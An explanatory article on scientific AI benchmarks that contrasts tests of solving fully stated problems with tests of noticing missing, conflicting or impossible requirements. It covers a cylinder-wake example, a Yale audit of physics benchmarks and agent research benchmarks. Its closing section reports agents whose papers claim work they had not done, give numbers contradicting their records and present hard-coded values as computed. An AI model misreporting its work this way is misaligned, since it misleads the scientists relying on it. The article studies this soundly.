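# Benchmarks for scientific AI: solving fully stated problems versus noticing missing or conflicting requirements

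## What a complete scientific task contains, and what the two kinds of benchmark score

Benchmarks for scientific AI are fixed sets of tasks that measure how well AI models do scientific work. Most consist of fully stated problems, such as a physics question with one numerical answer, and researchers check the model's answer against a known one. Requests from working scientists are often less tidy. A user may leave out a fact that the answer depends on, or write two statements that contradict each other, and somebody has to notice before any calculation is worth doing. A smaller and newer group of benchmarks measures whether AI models notice these gaps and contradictions. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly contrasts the two kinds of benchmark.

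The two kinds of benchmark are easier to compare once we know what must be settled before a scientific question has one answer. A standard problem from fluid mechanics illustrates this.

### Flow past a cylinder

Water flows past a long round rod that stands across the stream, and a user asks an AI model to describe the wake, the disturbed water behind the rod. The question sounds complete, but it has no single answer. The wake depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its internal friction:

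Re = UD/ν

Here U is the speed of the oncoming water, D is the diameter of the cylinder and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the kinematic viscosity, a measure of how strongly the fluid resists shearing relative to its density. The units cancel, so Re is a pure number. *PDF modeling of turbulent flows on unstructured grids* (2010) treats it as the only parameter that matters for this flow, so a thin wire in fast water and a thick pole in slow water have the same wake pattern if their Reynolds numbers are equal.

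Water has a kinematic viscosity of about 10⁻⁶ m²/s. For a cylinder 1 cm across, two different speeds give:

- at 0.01 m/s, Re = (0.01 × 0.01)/10⁻⁶ = 100
- at 1 m/s, Re = (1 × 0.01)/10⁻⁶ = 10,000

At a Reynolds number of about 100, vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder at regular intervals. At about 10,000, the wake is turbulent, but the thin layer of water against the cylinder still flows smoothly. *A Similarity Solution of Rear Stagnation-point Flow over a Flat Plate* (2021) describes both cases.

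Suppose the user wants the frequency at which the vortices come off, which also differs greatly between the two speeds. Engineers calculate it from the Strouhal number, St = fD/U, where f is the number of cycles per second. According to *PDF modeling of turbulent flows*, St rises with the Reynolds number while the flow stays smooth and then levels off at about 0.21. At 1 m/s, the frequency is about 0.21 × 1/0.01, or 21 cycles per second. At 0.01 m/s, it is below 0.21 cycles per second, so each cycle takes more than 4.7 seconds. A model that guesses the wrong speed will get the frequency wrong by a factor of more than 100, even if every line of its working is correct.

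The speed is only one part of the specification, which is the full statement of a task: its goal, the system under study, the assumptions, the data, the method where it matters, and the output the user wants. The method matters here because the flow is two-dimensional only up to a Reynolds number of 160 to 180, according to *Modelling of Flow Past Long Cylindrical Structures* (2020). At Re = 100, a simulation of one flat slice across the cylinder captures the wake and takes little computation. At Re = 10,000, the same simulation leaves out all the motion along the cylinder's length. The output matters because the exact velocity at one point and instant in a turbulent wake is extremely sensitive to the starting conditions, so a sensible request is for an average, such as the mean drag.

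### Missing, conflicting and impossible

If the task omits the speed, it has a missing requirement, which is a fact or choice that the answer depends on and that the task neither states nor implies. Every speed gives a valid wake. A model that picks 0.01 m/s without telling the user has made a silent assumption, and its description of regular vortices would not help a user whose pump runs at 1 m/s.

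The words "nor implies" matter in that definition because users leave out details they expect to be understood. A user who writes "water" and gives no temperature has usually implied room temperature, and asking about it would waste time. But in a heating circuit at 60 °C, the viscosity of water is about half its room-temperature value, so the Reynolds number at 0.01 m/s rises from 100 to about 200, which is past the two-dimensional limit. Whether an omission is a fault depends on what the user wants the answer for, and benchmark authors must judge this case by case.

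Conflicting requirements are statements in one task that cannot all be true or all be met. Suppose the user specifies water, a 1 cm cylinder, a speed of 1 m/s and a Reynolds number of 100. The formula gives 10,000, so at least one statement is wrong, and nothing in the task settles which. The user may have:

- copied the Reynolds number wrongly, and meant 10,000
- mistyped the speed, and meant 0.01 m/s
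- meant a fluid a hundred times as viscous as water
- meant a wire 0.1 mm thick

The last three all restore a Reynolds number of 100, so they share one wake pattern. Their frequencies differ because f = St × U/D, and U/D is 1 per second for the slow water, 100 for the thick fluid and 10,000 for the thin wire. A model that corrects the speed without saying so has therefore chosen one of four possible experiments.

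The statements in an impossible task can agree with one another and still describe something that cannot occur. For example, a user asks for the vortex frequency behind the same cylinder at 2 mm/s, where the Reynolds number is 20. *Simulation and Instability Investigation of the Flow around a Cylinder* (2019) describes the wake at that value as a pair of steady eddies, and no vortices come off the cylinder. Asking the user for more information won't produce a frequency, so the useful response is to decline to give a number and explain why.

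The Reynolds number of 20 is deliberately low because accounts of this flow differ slightly on where shedding begins. *Simulation and Instability Investigation* puts the start at a Reynolds number of 40, *Modelling of Flow Past Long Cylindrical Structures* at 47, and *Fully Turbulent Wakes at Low Reynolds Numbers* (2026) at about 48. An impossible task set at Re = 45 would grade models on a point where the literature varies.

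### Well-posed problems

Much of this overlaps with an older idea in mathematics, now called a well-posed problem. Jacques Hadamard set out its three conditions in 1902: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data, so that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

The task without a speed fails on uniqueness, because each speed produces a different wake. The task with Re = 100 and 1 m/s fails on existence, because no flow of water past a 1 cm cylinder has both properties. The request for a frequency at Re = 20 also fails on existence, but recognizing this requires knowledge of fluids, whereas simple arithmetic is enough to find the conflict between Re = 100 and 1 m/s.

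People tend to forget the continuity condition. A 1 cm cylinder in water reaches a Reynolds number of 47, the threshold for vortex shedding, at 4.7 mm/s, so a reported speed of "about 5 mm/s" doesn't settle whether the cylinder sheds any vortices. The strength of the oscillation can still be answered approximately, because it grows smoothly from zero at the threshold, but the frequency can't, because it has no value below the threshold and a definite one just above it.

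Hadamard's conditions do not quite define a good scientific task. Many real scientific problems are ill-posed, such as working out how heat was distributed in a metal bar an hour ago from its temperature now, and scientists handle them by adding explicit assumptions. A well-posed problem can also be the wrong one, and only the person who set the task can confirm that it is the problem they meant. For example, the wake at 0.01 m/s has a solution, but it doesn't help the user with the fast pump.

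### What each kind of test gives the model, and what it scores

A test of solving is a benchmark that gives the model a task meant to be complete and scores the answer or the finished work. A test of specification scores whether the model notices, names or resolves what is missing, conflicting or impossible in a task. Designers of specification tests commonly start with a sound task and plant a flaw in it by deleting or changing a value. Because they still have the original task, they know what a good response should find.

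The example of a 1 cm cylinder in water provides one item for a test of solving and three for a test of specification.

| What the user writes | Response that earns credit | Response that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 0.01 m/s; find the Reynolds number | 100 | Any other number |
| No speed; find the Reynolds number | A question about the speed | 100, from a speed the model assumed |
| Speed 1 m/s and Re = 100; describe the wake | A statement that the two disagree, and a question about which to keep | A confident description of either wake |
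| Speed 2 mm/s; find the vortex frequency | An explanation that the wake is steady | A frequency from the Strouhal formula |

The same output, 100, is right in one row and wrong in the next, so a score on one kind of test does not convert into a score on the other, even though the physics overlaps. Noticing the conflict in the third row requires some ability to solve, because a model needs the formula to spot it. But a model can know the formula and still never compare the two numbers.

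Each kind of test can score models wrongly. If a problem in a test of solving accidentally leaves out the speed, the reference answer is still a single number, so a model that asks for the speed loses the mark. If every task in a test of specification has a flaw, a model can score well by objecting to everything. Test designers can guard against this by including sound tasks and counting false alarms, the cases in which a model rejects or queries a sound task.

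### Keys, rubrics, judges and simulated users

The simplest way to score a response is to compare it with an answer key. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts with PhDs, is scored this way. OpenAI reports that its GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in November 2023, against 70% for human experts, and that GPT-5.2 reached 92% two years later.

An answer key is little help in scoring a page of reasoning or a clarifying question, because both can be worded in many acceptable ways. Benchmark authors instead write a rubric, a list of what a response must contain to earn each point, and often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to do the scoring. OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark uses 10-point rubrics with GPT-5 as the judge, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*.

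The reliability of such judges depends on what they have to decide. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports the largest comparison with working scientists so far. Language models generated research ideas from the papers of 6,749 scientists, who returned 25,139 sets of ratings on them. LLM judges agreed only weakly with these ratings, and telling a judge to adopt a scientist's persona barely helped. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the human ratings outperformed the leading general models by up to 27%. But these judges were rating how promising an idea was, which is a matter of taste. Checking whether a response asked for the speed is a much narrower task when the rubric names the speed as the missing item, so judges probably make fewer errors there than the weak agreement in Evans's study suggests.

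Tests of specification often also need someone to answer when the model seeks clarification. Clarification is a question or check that the model uses to obtain a missing requirement or settle a conflict. Hiring scientists for thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive, so benchmarks use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who set the task and answers from a hidden complete version. If the hidden version gives a speed of 0.01 m/s, the simulated user supplies that value when asked about the speed. Every model therefore gets a similar partner, but an unusually well-informed one, since a real user may not know the speed or realise that it matters.

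### From a score to a claim

Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports the claims people base on it. GPT-5.2's 92% on GPQA is good evidence that the model can answer hard multiple-choice science questions. It is much weaker evidence that the model would ask for the speed if a user forgot to give one, because no item in the test gives it a reason to ask. Claims often go further than the scores support. eWeek expects models with near-perfect results on FrontierScience's research tasks to work as "very good collaborators". That may be true, but it depends partly on whether scientists give the model a fully stated question.

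*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) provides some evidence on that. It studies more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. All three authors work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Liao as a paid contractor. They found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask the model what to investigate, while scientists developing a specific question usually supply it themselves and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the shares among messages about research ideas: in about 35% the scientist brought a specific question, in about 36% they asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea, in about 23% they asked it to propose the question, and the remaining 6% or so fitted none of these groups. In roughly three-fifths of these messages, then, the scientist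 was still forming the question, a stage that comes before a test of solving begins. The shares are approximate because an automatic tool sorted the messages and nobody read them to check the sorting, as 许 (2026) points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. The participants were also people who already wanted to use AI. Nor do the categories show how many of the specific questions lacked something the answer depended on, such as the speed in a question about a cylinder in water.

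## Physics benchmarks with a single answer, and what an expert audit found in them

Many physics problems end in one number or formula, which a computer can check. Closed-ended physics benchmarks use such problems to test problem-solving. An automatic grader compares the model's final answer with a single reference answer and usually doesn't score the working.

The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects. The paper introducing it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes each solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

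Physicists have since written research-level sets in the same format. Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *CMT-Benchmark*, collected 50 problems on condensed matter theory, which deals with solids and other systems of many interacting particles. Each problem had to have a single verifiable answer, and their software reads only the expression the model puts in a box at the end. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, present 71 unpublished challenges, each about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student. The more than 50 physicists who wrote them aimed to state every symbol, convention and unit, and chose answers that are hard to guess, such as lists of decimals or long formulas. Scripts check the answers within tolerances the physicists set. The solutions to 70 challenges are private, to keep them out of models' training data.

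Models did badly on both sets in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 30% of CMT-Benchmark and averaged 5.7% on the CritPt challenges. Pan and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet work as research assistants. But the way they made CMT-Benchmark's problems hard could also have let in faulty ones. Authors revised a problem until every model on their shared spreadsheet failed it, and then a second author reviewed it. Models also fail a problem when its reference answer is wrong, so catching such errors depended largely on the second author.

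### How the audit worked

In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reported an audit of six benchmarks. Most of the team are physicists at Yale. A few work at Jump Trading, a trading firm that helped to fund the study. Besides CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they examined:

- HLE-Physics, the physics questions in HLE
- PHYBench, whose problems range from high school to the Physics Olympiad
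- PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced problems
- UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems

The team ran GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the text-only questions, and physicists then sorted the apparent failures into three categories:

- A model error is a wrong answer to a sound problem with a correct reference answer.
- A grader error is a correct answer that the grader marked wrong.
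- A benchmark error is a fault in the problem or its reference answer, such as a wrong key, conflicting conditions or a missing assumption.

A missing assumption counts as a benchmark error only if a solver needs it to reach the intended answer and can't infer it unambiguously from the problem. By this rule, a question about the wake behind a cylinder in water is faulty if it omits the speed, but probably not if it omits the temperature.

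For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question they took on, whether or not a model had failed it. They outlined their own approach before reading any reference answer, and repaired faulty questions where they could. The other four benchmarks were too large for this, so PhD students reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run, and removed faulty ones instead of repairing them. In that run, the model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics.

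The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's results. Each score is an average over four attempts per question, except the pre-audit CritPt score, which is a five-attempt average from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A dash means the team could not count grader errors because it had no original verdicts on individual questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before → after | Score before → after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
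|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30 | – | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 21 | – | 5 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Ansari and colleagues class PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics as benchmarks drawn from public sources. Of 152 failures on these three, the reviewers attributed only 4 to the model, 91 to grader errors and 57 to benchmark errors.

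Multiplying each score by the number of questions shows that the scores rose for different reasons. GPT-5.6-Sol went from the equivalent of 26.5 correct answers to 78.5 on PHYBench, and from 13 to 70 on PRISM-Physics, mostly because a better grader recognized answers that were already right. On HLE-Physics, the total fell from 95.5 to about 91, but the score rose because the physicists removed 86 questions on which the model had earned almost no credit. Faulty questions should be removed, but the 78.7% depends heavily on whether those 86 were faulty.

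### Grader faults, wrong keys and missing information

The grader faults are the easiest to verify. PHYBench's grader compares the form of two formulas. For the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, √6P/18, but the grader gave no credit. On a PRISM-Physics problem about a diver, the model lost the mark for results that the reviewer called identical to the reference.

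Some reference answers are plainly wrong. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the reference answer is −√2. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the numerator and denominator can't be negative, and neither can their ratio. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, which the reviewer confirmed was correct.

In other cases the question is missing a requirement. One UGPhysics question is whether a damped oscillator can return to equilibrium faster than at critical damping, the setting that brings it to rest soonest without overshooting. The answer key is "no", but the model answered "yes". The reviewer agreed with the model and suggested that the question's author had meant to add "without overshoot".

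The audit counts wrong answer keys and faulty questions together. On CritPt, though, the reviewers never saw the official answers, so the 21 benchmark errors they found among 56 challenges must lie in the questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all of HLE and labelled missing information, ambiguous or contradictory wording, and wrong answers separately. It passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Where the question or the key had been wrong, eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on average after the revision.

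### A repaired question

One CMT-Benchmark question shows how much can depend on a few missing words. It concerns the quantum Ising model, a simple model of magnetism in which every site holds a spin, a tiny magnet that can point up or down. The question gives the energy as

H = −Σ σᶻᵢσᶻⱼ + h Σ σˣᵢ + g Σ σᶻᵢ

The first sum runs over neighboring sites and lowers the energy when two neighbors point the same way. The number h is the strength of a sideways field, which flips spins between up and down, and g is the strength of a field along the up-down direction. The model must say which of four statements are correct at zero temperature:

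- (a) Creating an excitation costs no energy when h = 1 and g = 0.
- (b) The system has a symmetry-breaking transition at some finite h.
- (c) At h = 10 and g = 1, the correlation between the up-down directions of two spins vanishes exponentially with distance.
- (d) At h = 0.1 and g = 1, the correlation between their sideways directions vanishes as a power law.

The reference answer was (a) and (c). GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b).

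Whether statement (a) is true depends on how the sum counts pairs of neighbors and how the spins are arranged, and the question specifies neither. In a long chain of spins, the smallest energy of a single excitation is 2|J − h|, where J is the strength of the coupling between two neighbors. If the sum counts each pair once, J is 1 and the energy at h = 1 is zero, so (a) is true. If the sum runs over i and j separately, it counts each pair twice, so J is 2, the energy at h = 1 is 2, and (a) is false. If the spins sit on a square grid instead, (a) is false even when each pair counts once, because the energy reaches zero only at an h of about 3.

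Whether statement (b) is true depends on g, but the question doesn't give the value of g for this statement. With g = 0, up and down are equivalent, and below a certain h the spins settle into one direction or the other. With any other g, the field favors one direction, so there is no up-down symmetry to break.

In statement (c), g tilts every spin slightly in the same direction, so even very distant spins remain correlated. If we ignore each spin's neighbors, we can estimate the average tilt as 1/√101, or about 0.1. The correlation levels off at roughly the square of that, 0.01, so (c) is false as written. Physicists often subtract this constant background, and the remainder, called the connected correlation, does vanish exponentially.

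The reviewer specified a chain and how to count its bonds, set g = 0 in (b), and asked for the connected correlation in (c). With these changes, the correct answer became (a), (b) and (c), which GPT-5.6-Sol gave on its first attempt. The original question had missing assumptions and also a wrong answer key, which left out the transition at g = 0. Because both faults can occur in the same question, they are hard to count separately.

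GPT-5.6-Sol accepted (a) in the original version, so it must have assumed a chain with each pair counted once. The grader checks only the final letters, so the model would have received the same mark whether or not it stated this assumption.

### Why the CritPt score rose

Repairs to the questions explain little of the rise on CritPt. The reviewers solved the challenges themselves to obtain reference answers, then used a language model to compare the responses with those answers. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on all 56 reviewed challenges with their original wording, and 87.5% after 19 were repaired and two dropped. These changes therefore account for only about 5 of the 55 percentage points.

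Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, citing the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. But they changed several things at once. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page describes runs without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools, while the Yale team ran GPT-5.6-Sol inside OpenAI's coding agent with tools enabled. Tools can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had none and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6% after the full correction. The new answer key is a greater worry, because a single reviewer handled each challenge and could use AI tools, though the reviewer had to verify the result independently. If a tool led the reviewer into the same mistake as the model, the audit would count that mistake as correct.

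Later results support the view that the original scores were much too low. On the original CritPt, the highest score in late November 2026 was 35.7%, from the much newer Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic, which makes Claude, obtained its own expert corrections to 31 problem statements, and Ansari and colleagues cite its result of 88.4% for Fable 5.1 on the corrected set. The CritPt team has also released a revised version, CritPt v2. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven frontier models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Each would therefore score at least 43% on the revised set, above the best score on the original, although CritPt v2 also lets models run code.

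GPT-5.6-Sol's 82.6% is equivalent to solving about 46 of the 56 challenges, but only 35 were free of faults. Even if it solved all 35 every time, it must have matched the reviewers' answers on about 11 of the 21 faulty ones without the information the reviewers added. One faulty challenge did not specify whether a coupling of 1 multiplies the Pauli matrices, a standard way of writing a spin, or spin operators half as large. The energy contains products of two spins, so the choice changes the answer by a factor of four. A model that happens to pick the intended convention gets full marks on such a question whether or not it mentions that there was a choice.

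### How far to trust the corrected scores

The same thing probably happened on the four benchmarks where reviewers saw only the questions GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong. If the model guessed a missing convention correctly, or gave the same wrong answer as the key, no reviewer checked the question and it stayed in the benchmark. CMT-Benchmark suggests that such cases are common. Reviewers found faults in 30 of its 50 questions, yet GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 61% on the original set. The 20 sound questions can account for at most 40 percentage points of that score, so at least 21 came from faulty questions.

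This selection also favors GPT-5.6-Sol over the other models. In the run used to choose which questions to audit, it had already answered 104 of the 116 remaining HLE-Physics questions correctly, according to the original grader. Before the audit, it scored 47.3% and Fable 5 scored 47.0%. Afterwards it led by 78.7% to 75.7%, but the selection could explain that lead. The general finding is more reliable than the ranking, because Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3, which scored 72.8% after the audit, improved by similar amounts even though their answers weren't used to select the questions.

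The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. Two people with access to an AI-generated preliminary review reviewed 196 of the 250 failures on these four benchmarks, and they disagreed on 56. A third review settled each disagreement. Most disagreements were about whether the grader or the benchmark was at fault, which doesn't affect the verdict on the model. On HLE-Physics, however, 13 of the 24 disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the model was at fault.

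A smaller check of HLE's physics questions found a lower rate of faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports close reviews of 99 questions, 16 of which had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. The reviewers dropped another 11 during labeling, some because they were ill-posed or inconsistent. Even if all 11 were faulty, the rate would be about 27%, compared with 43% in the Yale audit. The smaller check left out multiple-choice and recall questions, so the samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Yale reviewers were also quicker to call a question faulty. If they were too quick, some of the 86 questions they removed should count as the model's errors, and 78.7% is too high.

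### What a near-perfect score certifies

With these reservations, corrected scores of around 90% on five of the six benchmarks are good evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol can solve properly stated, closed-ended physics problems, but not that it can do research unaided. When Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents did not fully solve any of them.

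The scores also don't show that GPT-5.6-Sol can find the faults in a problem, because physicists found them instead. Some of the model's remaining errors suggest that it doesn't always keep track of what a problem states. On a PHYBench question about sodium light passing through two slits, all four attempts used the wavelength that the question explicitly excludes. On a CritPt challenge, one attempt assumed that certain parameters were real numbers when the question allowed complex ones. These examples come from 45 questions that the model usually got wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 45 involved this kind of error.

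The scoring does not reward a model for pointing out a fault in a question. One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but includes no distances or timings. GPT-5.6-Sol answered that there was not enough information to decide. The reviewer agreed, but the original grader marked the model wrong because the key was 33 nanoseconds. A random guess would have had a one-in-three chance of full marks. The auditors then removed the question, so the correct objection earned no credit in the new score either. Ansari and colleagues warn that training models to score well on flawed benchmarks risks reinforcing incorrect behavior. Guessing on a question like this is a clear example.

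Models that decline to answer do only slightly better in other formats. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In its test of legal work, an agent can abandon a task when required inputs are missing, but it then scores zero on the rubric. A correct refusal earns credit only if the benchmark's designers know in advance that the task can't be done, as when they deliberately make mechanics problems impossible.

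## Research workflows run by agents: how much of the task is written for them

Much scientific work takes days and produces programs, processed data and papers. Benchmarks for this work test agents, which are language models that can run commands, write files and work for hours. Even for these long tasks, benchmark designers write most of the specification, because a task with many acceptable results is hard to grade. SciCode, an earlier example, gives models research coding problems already divided into steps. Another is ScienceAgentBench, whose data-analysis programs average only 41 lines of code, according to *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

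### Seventy workflows and their tests

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, released in August 2026, contains 70 workflows that researchers contributed from their own work: 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, 9 in engineering and 8 in the Earth sciences. Researchers at Stanford University led the project with the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through the command line. The agent submits a concrete product, such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof, and passes if it meets the tests written for that task.

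In one *Terminal-Bench-Science* task, the agent uses satellite images from one melt season to sort 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, says in its online summary that the agent applies a labeling protocol written by experts. The task therefore specifies the goal, the lakes, the data and the method. The experts had already decided which signs in an image distinguish one kind of drainage from another, which may be the hardest scientific step.

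Other tasks leave more decisions to the agent. In one cosmology task, the agent must find what is wrong with a model of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and design an extension that removes the resulting bias. The agent chooses how to extend the model, but the task still specifies what the extension must achieve.

Researchers proposed 920 tasks for Terminal-Bench, of which reviewers approved 464, contributors built 386, and 70 reached the release. Terminal-Bench attributes this partly to the difficulty of specifying a task well enough to grade it rigorously. A senior reviewer checks whether each task is specified too little or too much, and the team runs a reference solution to confirm that it passes the tests. This shows only that the task can be done. The solution's author may have made choices that aren't in the instructions, so another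 competent scientist could follow the same instructions and fail. The team plans to retire any task found to be underspecified in later review.

At launch, Claude Opus 5 did best, solving the task in 63 of its 210 runs (30.0%). GPT-5.6-Sol solved 22.4%. These scores were out of date within weeks. On Snorkel AI's later leaderboard, GPT-6-Astra solves 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 solves 63.3%. Both models came out in September.

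Reviewers had calibrated the tasks to be hard for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which lowers those two models' scores. This probably explains little of the rise, though, because Claude Fable 5, which the team does not list among its calibration models, scored only 21.4%.

The benchmark's aim is for agents to take over technically demanding, time-consuming work while people define the research questions, form hypotheses, interpret and validate the results, and communicate the findings. A score of 68.1% therefore measures work that begins after a scientist has chosen the question. Tests of a finished product also reveal little about how the agent produced it, and agents sometimes reach a correct answer without the data.

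### Writing prompts for a fly experiment

A June 2026 case study by Horstmann and colleagues, at Cornell University and the Janelia research campus, describes in unusual detail how scientists write a specification. Their tasks come from fly optogenetics, in which researchers use light to control chosen nerve cells and film how the flies behave. Seven stages of software turn the video into a statistical test of whether the intervention changes how long a fly's foot stays on the ground at each step. Some stages take an expert days to months to build.

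The team's early prompts often included the algorithm the scientist had chosen, which tied agents to one method and reduced the task to implementing it. Extra details could also distract agents from the main problem. The team concluded that a prompt should describe the problem and leave the algorithm open. For example, the prompt for the stage that computes features of the flies' behavior gives the equation that defines each feature but no implementation details.

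Other prompts were underspecified. When a definition was ambiguous, an agent's result could differ from the reference for a defensible reason, so the team had to revise both the prompts and the scoring. Some prompts also lacked success criteria, and agents tended to submit work that was not good enough for the next stage. The team added explicit metrics and target thresholds so that agents could measure their own progress.

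Reviewing the prompts also exposed bugs in the scientists' reference code that had survived peer review.

Where correct labels exist, an agent passes if it does nearly as well as the scientist:

score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist)

The team worked with domain scientists to set the tolerance ε, which differs between tasks. The tolerance lets an agent use a different algorithm and still pass.

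Two of the stages suggest how much a stated criterion helps. Agents received labeled examples and a metric for locating 21 points on each fly's body. Most of the agents tested did this reliably, and their best version usually came at or near the end of the run. They received neither for following whole flies through the video, and all 12 attempts failed. In six of the eight attempts that went through more than one version, the agent submitted a worse version than an earlier one. The missing metric may not be the only cause, because following flies that block each other from view also requires good vision.

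The team then asked agents to run the whole pipeline. Some runs received only the raw data and the scientific goal, while others also received the prompts for all seven stages. None of the 12 runs passed the final statistical stage, and together they detected 1 of a possible 48 significant effects. The longer prompt did not help, which suggests that working out the steps was not the agents' main difficulty.

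When the team supplied correct results for all the earlier stages, three of six attempts at the final stage passed. Much of the failure therefore came from poor execution of the earlier stages, which a fuller specification could not fix.

These runs used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are now old. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the somewhat newer Opus 4.8 solved 10.5% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 63.3%, so current agents would probably do better on the fly pipeline too.

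### How a scientist's conditions become a rubric

The fly pipeline and Terminal-Bench-Science both use work that somebody has already done. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) gives agents 15 research problems that, as far as the scientists involved knew, nobody had published on. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, each proposed follow-ups to their own papers. The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a written specification. It must carry out the research and submit a new paper with code and logs.

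Each scientist began with a direction of two or three sentences and the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into a specification and two rubrics, and the scientists corrected the drafts line by line, making 112 edits in total.

Several edits removed the kinds of faults that would be included on purpose in a test of whether agents notice missing or conflicting requirements. One draft asked for a faster way of choosing measurements and required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version requires it on at least four of the five, and defines improvement as matching the final error of two older methods with at most half the measurements. The draft also implied that a software package already contained the two older methods, when it supplied only the parts needed to build them. An agent working from that draft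 would have had to discover the mistake itself.

Other edits gave the agent more freedom. A draft about neural networks that solve equations prohibited nearly all changes to the original network design. The edited version allows changes if the agent justifies and discloses them, tests their effect, and compares the networks using the same amount of compute.

The finished specification covers:

- the direction of the research and the background needed to pursue it
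- what must stay the same as in the original study, and what the agent may design
- the success conditions, required files and rules of conduct
- the computing resources

Agents do not receive the rubrics, but the specification states every condition that the rubrics check. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the difficulty lies in carrying out the idea. About half the directions are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. In these tasks, the agent must still decide which experiment would answer the question.

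The rubrics divide the conditions into narrow questions with defined passing answers, in three groups:

- Integrity questions are about whether the paper truthfully reports the work.
- Completeness questions are about the required files and content.
- Sufficiency questions are about the scientist's success conditions.

For each group, the score p is the fraction of questions passed. A submission is valid only if p = 1 in all three groups. GPT-6-Astra, the LLM judge, graded every submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if it passed at least three times.

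### Nine agents and no valid papers

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only one submission was complete, and none met all of a scientist's success conditions. The last column of the table combines the completeness and sufficiency questions.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
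|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The score of zero depends partly on the strict rule that a paper fails if it fails a single question. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same submissions, and its counts imply that each paper was judged on about 18 integrity questions and 61 others. GPT-6-Astra's papers failed about 10 of those 61 on average, so most were not close to valid. If a paper could pass a group of questions by passing 90% of them, eight of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers would be complete and four would meet the scientist's success conditions.

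### False reports and misplaced numbers

The judge's most common integrity findings were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). A submission could have several of these faults. Only two submissions presented hard-coded values as computed results.

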